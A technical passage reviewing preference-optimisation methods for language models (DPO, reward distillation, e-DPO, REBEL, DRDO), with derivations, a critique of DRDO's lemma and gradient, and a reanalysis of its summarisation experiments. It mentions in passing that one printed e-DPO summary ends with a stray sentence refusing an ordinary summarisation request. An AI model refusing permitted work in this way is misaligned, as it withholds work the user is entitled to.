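
Fisch and colleagues tested four combinations of these parts.

| Variant | What the policy fits | Forward KL term |
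|---|---|---|
| Distilled DPO (d-DPO) | one reward model's margins | no |
| Pessimistic DPO (p-DPO) | the labels, through the DPO loss | yes |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO (dp-DPO) | one reward model's margins | yes |
| Ensemble DPO (e-DPO) | the closest of several reward models | yes |

Only p-DPO has no teacher. In a simplified analysis that evaluates the KL term only on the labelled responses, p-DPO's target margin is $\log(\frac{\beta}{\gamma} - 1)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, this is $\log 9$, or 2.20, for every pair. Conservative DPO has the same target at an assumed flip rate of 10%. The KL term makes the margin finite but can't make it smaller for pairs on which people are almost evenly divided, because it contains no information about that division.

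### The length-bias experiment

The main experiment tested whether distillation helps when the training pairs misrepresent what people prefer. Fisch and colleagues first trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences between Reddit summaries, then replaced the human labels with the oracle's. After relabelling, the longer summary won 61% of the time, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens.

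They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the share of pairs won by the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. At the 20% setting, a method could easily learn that short summaries are better, although the oracle tends to favour long ones. All the policies and reward models started from Palm-2-XS, a small Google model. The policies were also fine-tuned with supervision on human-written summaries. The teachers for d-DPO and dp-DPO learned only from the same biased sets as the policies.

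For e-DPO, the researchers trained five reward models on subsets of each training set, chosen so that the longer summary was preferred in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of pairs. The models therefore differed in how much they favoured length. The final measure was the oracle's average score for the summaries each policy wrote for test prompts.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, all three methods with a teacher beat both DPO and IPO, with p-values below 0.01, and e-DPO generally did best. When it won more than 60% of the time, d-DPO scored highest and again beat DPO and IPO significantly. Pessimistic DPO did no better than the methods with a teacher, so the KL term alone doesn't explain the gains.

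The researchers also recorded which of the five reward models the e-DPO policy matched best. On data biased towards short summaries, the closest match was often a model trained on the opposite bias. This probably explains much of e-DPO's advantage, but training such a model requires knowing that length is the misleading feature. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training doesn't require this knowledge, but it brought no gain.

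This experiment shows that a teacher trained on biased pairs can produce a better policy than training on those pairs alone. Because the oracle supplied every label and the bias came from choosing which pairs to keep, the experiment tests biased sampling rather than random label flips. The results also aren't broken down by how close the preferences were, so they don't show whether distillation handles near-even pairs better than DPO.

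With no artificial bias, the difference was small. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, Fisch and colleagues obtained these results:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-DPO against the fine-tuned starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against the fine-tuned starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the fine-tuned starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
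| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Distillation from one teacher tied exactly with DPO when the judge compared them directly. The ensemble won by 2.8 percentage points, a gap that would need about 4,700 comparisons to reach significance at the 5% level.

### Does e-DPO diverge on near-even pairs?

Nath and colleagues argue that e-DPO fails on near-even pairs, which DRDO is designed for. In their Lemma 2, they state that training with e-DPO on these pairs drives the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, relative to the reference, to infinity, and that every policy minimising the loss gives the losers zero probability.

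This contradicts the assumptions of the lemma. Assumption 1 in their paper makes the true reward finite everywhere, and the proof itself derives the equation that holds when the distillation loss is zero:

$$r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y') = \beta h$$

Here $h$ is the log of the ratio that supposedly goes to infinity. The left side is a difference between two finite numbers, so $h$ and the ratio must also be finite. Nath and colleagues' Proposition 2 sets the reward difference on near-even pairs to zero, which makes the ratio 1. Using the example pair's more exact margin of 0.20 instead of zero, the ratio is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$. Proposition 6 in Fisch and colleagues' paper also gives a finite ratio for any finite teacher margin.

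The proof obtains infinity by taking the right-hand side from Lemma 1(b), which concerns DPO on pairs with one recorded winner. But in this case, the policy that minimises the DPO loss on a label doesn't minimise the distillation loss. Assumption 1 also includes the coverage condition from Theorem 1, under which the distillation loss has only one minimiser, the optimal policy for the RLHF objective.

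The best defence of the lemma is that a real teacher only estimates the true reward. Nath and colleagues note in the proof that reward estimates can grow very large without regularisation. A teacher trained too long on single labels might give the near-even pair a margin of 9.21, equivalent to a 99.99% preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, distillation would then change the odds by a factor of $10^{40}$. The ratio is still finite, but in practice the policy would never write the losing summary. This failure comes from the teacher's overfitting, which the distillation loss passes on to the policy.

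This defence applies equally to DRDO, whose teacher learns from the same kind of single labels through the same log-sigmoid loss. An extra language-modelling term in the teacher's training may improve how well it generalises, but it doesn't limit the margins. Nath and colleagues argue elsewhere that fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood avoids DPO's problem because rewards are scalars, if the data have enough coverage. But margins between scalar rewards can still be large, and if coverage does keep the teacher's margins reasonable, e-DPO benefits as much as DRDO.

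A weaker form of the lemma is correct. When the dataset covers few responses, the distillation loss permits a policy like the second one in the earlier table, which gives almost no probability to either summary. This problem is not specific to near-even pairs, and the forward KL term in e-DPO discourages such a policy. The proof omits both that term and the ensemble, although the e-DPO baseline that DRDO beat in Nath and colleagues' experiments used three reward models.

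### Related targets for regression

Two other groups independently arrived at the same squared loss in 2024. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses it in repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy generates one response to each prompt, and a second response comes from either the same policy or a fixed dataset. The next policy then learns to match the difference in reward between the two responses. The log ratio compares the new policy with the previous round's policy rather than with a fixed reference, and a learning rate $\eta$ replaces $1/\beta$.

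Sampling from the current policy reduces the coverage problem. If the policy starts to favour a response outside the original dataset, that response will soon appear in the training data and receive a score. However, repeated rounds also sharpen slight preferences. With $\eta = 1$ and a perfect fit, each round multiplies the odds on the near-even pair by 1.22, which gives a factor of 7.4 after ten rounds and 55 after twenty.

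REBEL's experiments concern general performance, not noisy labels. With models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL outperformed PPO and DPO at summarizing Reddit posts. *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching*, by Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda, tests an offline version on Anthropic's dialogues with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and reports twice DPO's reward margin. But a larger margin is not necessarily better, since doubling a correct margin on the near-even pair would make it wrong.

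Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, propose value-based calibration. Their motivating case has two responses with nearly identical rewards and a third with a very different one. A method that uses only the order can leave a good response's probability closer to the bad one's than to its near-equal's. They sample several responses per prompt from the supervised model, score them, and divide each reward gap by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt:

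$$\text{target} = \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards for } x}$$

This stops prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating training, but it also removes information about how strong a preference is. With only two responses, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the target is always 2 in favour of the higher-scoring response, and the near-even and clear pairs again have the same target. With more responses, a gap of 0.20 can still produce a large target if all the responses are about equally good. In Mao and colleagues' tests on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, their method beat methods that use only the order of the rewards, on both dialogues and summaries.

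The three squared-error methods differ as follows:

| Method | Target | Policy in the denominator of the log ratio | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | reward gap | frozen reference | fixed dataset |
| REBEL | reward gap | policy from the previous round | current policy, with or without a fixed dataset |
| Value-based calibration | reward gap divided by its spread for the prompt | supervised model | supervised model, sampled once |

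In NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), the target is one of several design choices. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, use RPO as a common framework for DPO, IPO and several other methods, so they can vary one choice at a time: the objective, the number of responses per prompt, or whether the reward is implicit or explicit. This is useful because a comparison between DPO and a distillation method often changes more than one of these.

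Two methods from 2025 take their signal from a larger language model trained with DPO, and neither regresses on reward differences. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) introduces Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), which keeps the DPO loss and adds a term to the margin. The term is based on the teacher's value function, which estimates how good a partly written response is. It is a form of potential-based shaping, and Kwon and colleagues prove that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The term can guide a small model during training, but adding a fixed finite number to the margin only shifts the DPO loss curve, so with a single label the loss still has no finite minimum.

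*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADPA, which trains a student using an advantage computed for each token. The advantage is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the token's probability under a DPO-trained teacher to its probability under the same model before DPO. The student learns to maximise the average advantage over responses it has generated, while a supervised loss on reference answers preserves its general abilities. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, DPO changed the score of a 500-million-parameter model by −0.02 and that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model by +0.07. A version of ADPA that starts from a student already distilled from the teacher raised the scores by 0.21 and 0.60.

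Maximising an advantage can give the student stronger preferences than matching it would. If one token has an advantage of 0.20 and the alternatives have none, the average advantage is highest when the student always chooses that token, and only the supervised loss and the limited length of training keep it from doing so. Matching a margin of 0.20 would leave the alternatives some probability. ADPA and TVKD also depend on a teacher trained with DPO, whose preferences may already be too strong on pairs with only one label.

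## How DRDO combines a reward target with preference labels

DPO learns from preference labels without a reward model, while reward distillation copies a reward model and ignores the labels. Nath and colleagues introduced DRDO in October 2024 to use both, and revised the paper in January 2025. They object that IPO gives every label the same target, so it doesn't capture how strong a preference is, and that e-DPO ignores the labels and depends entirely on its reward models.

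DRDO first trains a teacher model on the preference pairs and freezes it. The student, which is the policy that developers will use, starts as a supervised fine-tuned model with an extra output for rewards. For each pair, the teacher and the student both score the two responses, and the student also computes the probability of writing each one. A single update then lowers the sum of two terms, one for the scores and one for the preference label. The student's reward output is needed only during training.

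### A teacher that can still write

In an ordinary reward model, a reward head, which outputs a score, takes the place of the layer that predicts tokens. Nath and colleagues keep both layers and train them together, following Yang, Ding and colleagues in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024). If $\pi_T$ is the teacher's own distribution over text, its loss is

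$$\mathcal{L}_T = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\lambda)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda \log \pi_T(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The part with $\sigma$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other part falls as the teacher gives the winner's text a higher probability. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.01. (The paper calls it $\alpha$, a letter it also uses for a setting in the student's loss.)

Both layers take the same hidden states as input, which are the numbers produced by the shared part of the network. Training on rewards alone can reshape those states to suit the pairs in the dataset. Nath and colleagues argue that keeping the states useful for generating text improves the scores on unfamiliar responses and makes the scores harder to exploit. The student benefits because its quality depends on the teacher's. They report that the extra term also helped their teachers generalise.

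The regulariser doesn't prevent overconfidence, because multiplying the reward head's weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 but leaves the hidden states, and therefore the language-modelling loss, unchanged.

### The reward term

Let $\Delta r$ be the teacher's margin between winner and loser, and let $\Delta g$ be the difference between the two scores from the student's reward head. The reward term is

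$$(\Delta r - \Delta g)^2$$

As in reward distillation, the student only has to match the difference between the scores. Nath and colleagues give this term no adjustable weight, so that it can regularise the whole loss, and they expect its squared form to stabilise training. The term can be computed without a preference label, although their complete loss uses only labelled pairs.

The formula looks almost the same as Fisch and colleagues' loss, but it acts on a different quantity. In their method, matching the teacher's margin determines how far the policy's odds move. In DRDO, a separate head produces the student's margin, so it can match the teacher's exactly, regardless of the odds the policy gives the two responses.

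DRDO's reward term affects the text only by changing the layers that the reward head shares with the token layer. If a developer froze those layers, the head could move towards the teacher's scores without changing any output probability. Sharing layers may still help, because features that predict reward could also make good responses easier to write, and full-parameter training lets the reward term shape those features. But the loss doesn't require the policy's probabilities to agree with the student's reward scores.

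This arrangement adds little computing overhead. For the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini, the added reward head has 0.003% as many parameters as the token layer. Developers can compute all the teacher's scores before policy training, so the teacher needn't stay in memory. Nath and colleagues estimate that their e-DPO baseline, which uses three reward models, needs roughly three times the computing resources of DRDO. They also suggest that precomputed scores would allow a teacher from a different model family, but they didn't test this.

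### The preference term

The preference term uses the recorded label and the student's probabilities. Write $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the probabilities of the winner and the loser. The term is

$$F = -\alpha\,(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\pi_w}{1-\pi_l}, \qquad p_w = \sigma(\log \pi_w - \log \pi_l) = \frac{\pi_w}{\pi_w + \pi_l}$$

so $p_w$ is the winner's share of the two responses' combined probability. Nath and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0, 1, 2 and 5, and chose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2$.

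The factor $(1-p_w)^\gamma$ comes from focal loss, which Lin and colleagues developed for object detection, where easy background examples far outnumber the others. The factor shrinks the contribution of examples that the model already gets right. With $\gamma = 2$, it is 0.81 at $p_w = 0.1$, 0.25 at $p_w = 0.5$, and 0.01 at $p_w = 0.9$.

Nath and colleagues contrast this with DPO's $\beta$, which is the same for every pair. They want larger updates when the preference signal is weak, with $p_w$ near one half, and smaller ones when it is strong. But DPO's updates also have a weight for each pair, which falls as the policy learns the label. The larger change is that DRDO's weight depends on the policy's raw probabilities, so its starting value depends on which response the policy already gives a higher probability. DPO's weight depends on how far the policy's odds have moved from the reference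 policy's, so it starts out equal for every pair.

DRDO has no reference policy. This saves memory and removes $\beta$, but it also removes the direct penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nath and colleagues argue that the policy stays within the data distribution because distillation and policy learning use the same pairs. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't guarantee this, because DPO also does so and can still move probability to text outside the dataset. In a small test on 40 prompts, DRDO at $\gamma = 2$ diverged from the starting model by 1.63 per token after 400 steps, compared with 0.44 for DPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

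### The full gradient

Let $z_w = \log \pi_w$ and $z_l = \log \pi_l$, and call the log ratio in the preference term $u$:

$$u = z_w - \log(1 - e^{z_l})$$

Two distinct responses can't have a combined probability above 1, so $\pi_w \le 1 - \pi_l$ and $u$ is never positive. Both the weight and the log ratio depend on the policy, so the product rule gives two parts. Since $\nabla p_w = p_w(1-p_w)(\nabla z_w - \nabla z_l)$, the gradient is

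$$\nabla F = \underbrace{\alpha\gamma(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\,p_w\,u\,(\nabla z_w - \nabla z_l)}_{\text{from the weight}} \;-\; \underbrace{\alpha(1-p_w)^{\gamma}\Big(\nabla z_w + \frac{\pi_l}{1-\pi_l}\nabla z_l\Big)}_{\text{from the log ratio}}$$

Nath and colleagues derive both parts but analyse only the part from the log ratio. They label its term for the winner an increase and its term for the loser a decrease. The label for the loser is wrong because both terms have the same sign and gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this part raises the probability of both responses.

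The mistake comes from the fraction in DRDO's formula, which divides by $1-\pi_l$. Unlikelihood training, which the paper cites as a source, lowers the probability of unwanted text by adding $-\log(1-\pi_l)$ to the loss. Adding this term would put $\pi_w(1-\pi_l)$ inside the logarithm. The fraction appears in both versions of the paper and in the pseudocode.

The part of the gradient from the weight supplies the missing contrast. Because $u$ is negative, descent on this part raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's by the same amount. Nath and colleagues drop it because $\alpha$ is small and the focal weight is at most 1. But both parts of the gradient contain $\alpha(1-p_w)^\gamma$, so neither factor affects their relative size. The contrast part is $\gamma p_w |u|$ times the size of the other part.

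If two responses each have a log probability of −100, typical of 100 tokens averaging −1 each, then at $p_w = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$ the contrast has a coefficient of $2 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 100$. The winner's term in the retained part of the gradient has a coefficient of 1. The loser's term there has a coefficient of about $10^{-44}$, so its wrong sign makes no practical difference. In ordinary focal loss, which multiplies the weight by $-\log p_w$, the gradient through the weight is only 1.4 times as large as the rest of the gradient at the same setting.

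### When averaging changes the direction

These figures use the sum of a response's token log probabilities, as Nath and colleagues describe in their gradient analysis. Many preference methods instead divide this sum by the number of tokens to avoid favouring short responses. If an implementation of DRDO did so, $\pi_l$ would become a typical per-token probability, and $1-\pi_l$ would no longer be almost exactly 1.

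The table shows the negative derivative of the loss with respect to each log probability, in multiples of $\alpha$, at $p_w = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$. A positive value means that gradient descent makes the response more likely. The last two columns replace the division with the multiplication that unlikelihood training implies.

| Log probability of each response | Winner, as printed | Loser, as printed | Winner, multiplied | Loser, multiplied |
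|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, −100 | +25.25 | −25.00 | +25.25 | −25.00 |
| Average, −2 | +0.71 | −0.42 | +0.79 | −0.58 |
| Average, −1 | +0.39 | +0.01 | +0.61 | −0.51 |
| Average, −0.5 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.61 | −0.74 |

If the loss as printed uses average log-probabilities per token, it stops lowering the loser's probability once the typical token has a probability above about 36%. At an average log-probability of −0.5, or 61% per token, it raises the loser's probability 3.5 times as strongly as the winner's. The two averaged probabilities can add up to more than 1, which makes $u$ positive and reverses the contrast.

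During training of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student, the log probabilities of the losing responses fell more under DRDO than under DPO or e-DPO. This is consistent with the full gradient with sums, but it would also be consistent with code that averages and multiplies, so the curve alone doesn't show which formula the experiments used. The rest of this section uses sums and the printed formula.

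### The weight depends on length

When token log probabilities are summed, a longer response usually has a lower probability because it contains more tokens. In DPO, the reference policy's log probability largely offsets this. DRDO has no such offset, so small differences in length can determine the weight. The table assumes an average log probability of −1 per token and a losing response of 100 tokens.

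| Length of winner | $p_w$ | Focal weight | Push on loser, in multiples of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 tokens | 0.993 | 0.00004 | −0.008 |
| 100 tokens | 0.500 | 0.25 | −25 |
| 105 tokens | 0.007 | 0.99 | −1.4 |

A winner that is five tokens shorter than the loser gets almost no update, as if the policy had already learned the preference. A winner that is five tokens longer gets nearly the maximum weight, but there is little contrast with the loser because $p_w$ is so small. The winner's log probability gets a push of 2.4. The preference term contrasts the two responses strongly only if the policy gives them similar total probabilities. For other pairs, it mostly does nothing or raises the winner's probability, much as supervised fine-tuning would.

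Averaging the log probabilities would remove most of this effect, but also most of the variation in the weight. If the winner's and loser's averages differ by 0.5, the weight is 0.14 when the winner's is higher and 0.39 when the loser's is higher.

Nath and colleagues suggest a higher $\gamma$ for a policy that starts from supervised fine-tuning, since it probably already favours the winning responses, and a lower $\gamma$ otherwise. Response lengths would also affect the choice.

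### Where repeated labels would settle

For long responses, $|u|$ barely changes when the odds between two responses change by a modest factor. Treat it as a constant $L$. If a share $s$ of many labels favours the first response and $p$ is that response's share of the pair's probability, the average preference term is

$$\alpha L\,\big[s(1-p)^{\gamma} + (1-s)\,p^{\gamma}\big]$$

At $\gamma = 2$ this is $\alpha L$ times the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $2\alpha L(p - s)$, so the minimum is at $p = s$. With all 20 votes in the data, the policy would split its probability 55 to 45 on the near-even pair and 90 to 10 on the clear pair. The next table gives the results for other values of $\gamma$, ignoring the reward term's influence through the shared layers.

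| $\gamma$ | Weight at $p_w = 0.1$ | Weight at $p_w = 0.5$ | Weight at $p_w = 0.9$ | Best $p$, 11 of 20 labels | Best $p$, 18 of 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 55% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.00001 | 51% | 63% |

This is a better argument for $\gamma = 2$ than the one in the paper. Nath and colleagues chose the value by validation and noted that it was also chosen in earlier work on focal loss. They attribute unstable training at higher $\gamma$ to larger penalties, but a higher $\gamma$ lowers the focal weight at every $p_w$ between 0 and 1. The full gradient partly supports their explanation, because the contrast also has a factor of $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 2 to 5 strengthens the contrast when $p_w$ is below about 0.26 and weakens it above that. At $\gamma = 0$ there is no contrast, and the term amounts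 to supervised fine-tuning on the recorded winners.

With enough labels, DPO's implicit reward also matches the vote share, but a low $\beta$ makes the resulting policy favour the majority's choice more strongly than the votes do. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy splits 88 to 12 on the near-even pair. DRDO's preference term at $\gamma = 2$ does not exaggerate the majority's preference this way, so it would preserve an even split better, though a policy that picks the majority's favourite more often would usually earn a higher reward.

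### Near-even pairs

With a single label, $s$ is 1 and the best value of $p$ is 1 at any positive $\gamma$. The preference term, like DPO, therefore has no finite target for the odds, but it raises them much more slowly. Suppose the two summaries start with equal probabilities, $L$ is 100, and small gradient steps change the log odds directly, as in the earlier calculation for DPO. The log odds reach about 6.4 after the same 10,000 units of training and 8.8 after a hundred times as much. DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ moved them by 46 and 92.

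The slower growth is a practical advantage, because the squared factor makes updates fade quickly once the policy favours the winner. But log odds of 6.4 are still odds of about 630 to 1, for a pair on which people split 11 to 9. If the one vote went to the less popular summary, the policy favours the wrong summary by those odds. The clear pair would get the same preference updates if the policy gave its two summaries the same starting probabilities.

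Nath and colleagues see the continuing updates as the method's main advantage. They say DRDO's weight stays active when $p_w$ is near its true value of one half, and training continues until the winning and losing probabilities are far apart. But if people and the policy are both evenly split, the policy already matches them, and pushing the probabilities apart makes the match worse.

Their argument works better for pairs that are hard for the policy but don't split annotators almost evenly. A policy may give both responses equal probability because it hasn't yet learned a preference that 90% of people share, in which case it should keep learning. The weight can't distinguish these pairs from near-even ones because it measures the policy's confidence rather than the annotators' agreement. DPO also keeps learning on the hard pairs.

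The teacher's margin could help tell the cases apart, but it affects only the reward term, not the focal weight. If the student's scores start out equal and the teacher has learned the correct margins, the size of the reward term's slope is 0.4 on the near-even pair and 4.4 on the clear pair, so the shared layers get a stronger reward signal from the clear pair. It would take an experiment to find out whether this changes what the student writes, because the preference term still pushes both winners towards a share of 100%.

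Opposing labels on similar pairs can replace repeated votes on a single pair, as they can for DPO. If the student can't distinguish many near-even pairs, the preference term at $\gamma = 2$ will settle near a 55% share for the kind of response that the majority prefers. The improvement over a single vote then comes from the student averaging the labels, which doesn't require a teacher.

### Flipped labels

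Suppose the policy gives the first summary in the clear pair 90% of the two summaries' combined probability. A correct label then has $p_w = 0.9$ and a focal weight of 0.01, while a flipped label has $p_w = 0.1$ and a focal weight of 0.81. Under the simplified gradient, the flipped label would have 81 times the influence of the correct one.

The full gradient gives a smaller figure. The contrast is proportional to $p_w(1-p_w)^2$, which makes the flipped label 9 times as influential as the correct one. DPO has the same ratio when its implicit margin predicts a 90% preference. This imbalance also lets the policy stop at the right place, since 18 votes with a push of 1.8 each exactly balance 2 votes with a push of 16.2 each.

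| $p_w$ | Focal weight | Push on winner, in multiples of $\alpha$ | Push on loser, in multiples of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | +2.9 | −2.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | +17.0 | −16.2 |
| 0.33 | 0.44 | +30.1 | −29.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | +25.3 | −25.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | +1.8 | −1.8 |

The push on the loser is strongest at $p_w = 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is one third when $\gamma = 2$, and falls towards zero as $p_w$ decreases further, while DPO's weight keeps rising towards 1. Flipped labels may therefore harm DRDO less than DPO when the policy strongly favours the response labelled as the loser, even though Nath and colleagues describe the focal weight as amplifying corrections on such pairs. The log ratio still gives the labelled winner in these pairs a small push upwards.

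This tolerance is a drawback when the label is right and the policy is wrong, because the contrast is then too weak to correct the policy. $p_w$ also depends on length, so a low value may not reflect the policy's estimate of quality. If the log-probability averages −1 per token in both responses, a recorded winner two tokens longer than the loser has a $p_w$ of 0.12.

DRDO's loss does not correct for the share of flipped labels. With many labels, the preference term and the teacher both fit the observed preference. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers that preference from 90% to 74% on the clear pair, and the student's reward head copies the teacher's error. When flips are rare and scattered, a teacher may still rank a mislabeled pair correctly by using similar examples. The reward term and the preference term then pull the shared layers towards opposite rankings, and the loss has no rule for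 choosing between them.

### Disagreement between groups and inconsistent choices

Nath and colleagues mainly assume that one teacher, given enough data, can approximate human preferences. They didn't design DRDO for groups with different values. They note that methods for such groups typically need several reward models or a policy that takes the desired values as an input, and that combining reward dimensions often requires assuming they add linearly.

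A perfectly fitted teacher gives the near-even pair a margin of 0.20 whether the 20 people are nearly indifferent or belong to two groups with firm, opposite tastes. With enough labels, the preference term at $\gamma = 2$ would still keep 45% of the pair's probability on the minority's summary. Both groups would then sometimes get the summary they like, but the policy's choice wouldn't depend on which group was asking.

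DRDO can't represent a cycle either. When all three comparisons in the earlier cycle among A, B and C are equally common, the best-fitting teacher scores are equal, so every reward target is zero. The preference term is also lowest when the three responses have equal probabilities, because a policy gives each response one probability, whatever it is compared with.

Nath and colleagues' objection to Bradley–Terry methods therefore applies to their own teacher. When preferences are inconsistent, the teacher's scores depend on which comparisons the dataset contains, and the student's reward head would learn the resulting differences.

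## What the DRDO experiments show

The DRDO loss treats a single label in much the same way whether the pair is near-even or clear, so the claim that the method handles near-even pairs especially well depends on experiments. In 2024, Nath and colleagues tested DRDO on small models: Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and four models from the older OPT family (125 million to 2.7 billion). DRDO beat DPO and e-DPO in nearly every comparison, but the experiments don't show that its lead came from near-even pairs.

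### Easy and hard pairs

The main experiment used pairs of Reddit summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Nath and colleagues divided the pairs by the labeler's confidence and by edit distance, which is how much text must change to turn one summary into the other. The easy set contained pairs in the upper half on both measures, and the hard set contained pairs in the lower half on both.

| Training set | Pairs | Mean confidence | Mean edit distance (normalised) |
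|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44,709 | 5.01 | 0.12 |
| Easy | 10,136 | 7.31 | 0.15 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.09 |

They trained Phi-3-Mini on each set with DRDO, DPO and e-DPO, starting from supervised fine-tuning on human-written Reddit summaries. The policies then summarised 1,000 news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, a kind of text that the preference data didn't contain. GPT-4o picked the better of two summaries, with a human-written one in the prompt for reference, and the researchers swapped the order to counter position bias. DRDO's win rates were:

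| Training set | Against e-DPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.27% | 80.78% |
| Easy | 80.92% | 79.11% |
| Hard | 79.01% | 79.79% |

With this many articles, each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The win counts imply that GPT-4o gave a usable verdict on only 926 to 943 articles per comparison, although the paper says fewer than 10 were missing. Even if every missing verdict were a loss, DRDO would win at least 73% of the time. The margins don't cover variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one figure per comparison.

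Nath and colleagues say the results confirm their hypothesis that DRDO learns preferences more effectively, especially from the hard set. But DRDO's lead was not clearly larger on the hard set. From the easy set to the hard set, its win rate rose by 0.7 points against DPO and fell by 1.9 points against e-DPO, each with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Taken at face value, these results support a general advantage more than a particular advantage on near-even pairs.

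DRDO's lead over DPO didn't grow on the smaller sets, which is more surprising given the amount of training. With 1,000 updates of 64 pairs, training covers the full set about 1.4 times and each smaller set more than six times. DPO's margins on single labels keep growing with repetition, so the extra passes might have been expected to widen DRDO's lead. However, the sets also differ in size and content.

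In another analysis, DRDO's win rate tended to rise with the length of the article, which Nath and colleagues use as a measure of distance from the training data. They add that the win rates of DPO and e-DPO tended to fall, but this follows from the rise in DRDO's. They grouped the 1,000 articles by length into 50-token bands. A band with 50 articles would have a margin of error of about 11 points at an 80% win rate.

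### What the confidence split measured

The hard set probably wasn't hard in the intended sense. The labels come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose nine-point scale runs from confidence that one summary is better to confidence that the other is. *DecipherPref* (2023), which analyses the same data, explains that both 1 and 9 mean a definite preference. A doubtful labeler would choose a number near 5. A sample record in the *Learning to summarize from human feedback* repository fits this reading, since the labeler chose the second summary and gave a confidence of 8.

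If a labeler rates the near-even pair 6 and the clear pair 1, splitting the raw ratings at their median would put the near-even pair in the "high-confidence" half and the clear pair in the "low-confidence" half.

The means suggest that the pairs were sorted by which summary won. The easy set's mean is 2.31 above the midpoint of the scale and the hard set's is 2.33 below it, so labelers' preferences were about equally strong in both. A set of doubtful pairs should have a raw mean near the midpoint, 5. *DecipherPref* reports that labelers rated the better summary "possibly" better in 26% of pairs, "likely" in 25%, "very likely" in 19% and "definitely" in 30%. If these levels lie one to four steps from the midpoint, sorting pairs by which summary won would give means of about 7.5 and 2.5, close to those of the easy and hard sets.

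The sizes of the two sets support the same conclusion. Including the pairs held back for validation, they contain 11,263 and 11,112 pairs, each almost exactly a quarter of 44,709, as one would expect if edit distance and the confidence number were unrelated. Real confidence should be lower when two summaries are worded alike, but which summary won has no obvious connection to edit distance.

Nath and colleagues may have converted the ratings before splitting them, and the code they submitted with the paper could show whether they did. If they didn't, the two sets differ mainly in edit distance and in which summary the labeler preferred. Edit distance is a poor proxy for how evenly preferences are split, because changing a word or two, such as the time of a meeting, can make a response wrong. In that case, the similar win rates would not be evidence for or against a special advantage on near-even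 pairs.

### Human-written summaries as opponents

GPT-4o also compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones. In the paper's table, it preferred the human summary to DRDO's 52.82% of the time, to e-DPO's 54.38% and to DPO's 58.54%. Yet Nath and colleagues write that GPT-4o narrowly preferred the generated summaries. The table is probably right, because they also say DRDO did best of the three, which is true only if the percentages are wins for the human summaries.

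On this measure, DRDO is 5.7 points ahead of DPO and 1.6 ahead of e-DPO. The margin of error on each difference is about 4.4 points, so only the lead over DPO is clear. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these results imply that DRDO should beat DPO about 56% of the time and e-DPO about 52%, much less than the roughly 80% it won in the direct comparisons.

The prompts differed, since the human summary was a reference in one and an opponent in the other. Another possible cause is a small defect that recurs in the other methods' output. One losing e-DPO summary printed in the paper is adequate but ends with a stray sentence refusing the request. Such a flaw could decide a comparison between two similar summaries but matter less against a human summary that differs in many ways. The 80% win rates measure only how often GPT-4o preferred DRDO's summary, so the average difference in quality may be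 much less impressive.

### UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval

The experiment on model size used UltraFeedback. Each policy answered test prompts at four sampling temperatures, where a higher temperature gives more varied text. DRDO's own teacher then scored the responses, and the response with the higher score won. This table shows DRDO's win rates averaged over the four temperatures.

| Student | Against the fine-tuned starting model | Against DPO | Against e-DPO |
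|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 53% | 62% | 54% |
| OPT-350M | 61% | 68% | 66% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 64% | 79% |
| OPT-2.7B | 80% | 64% | 79% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 72% | 84% | 60% |

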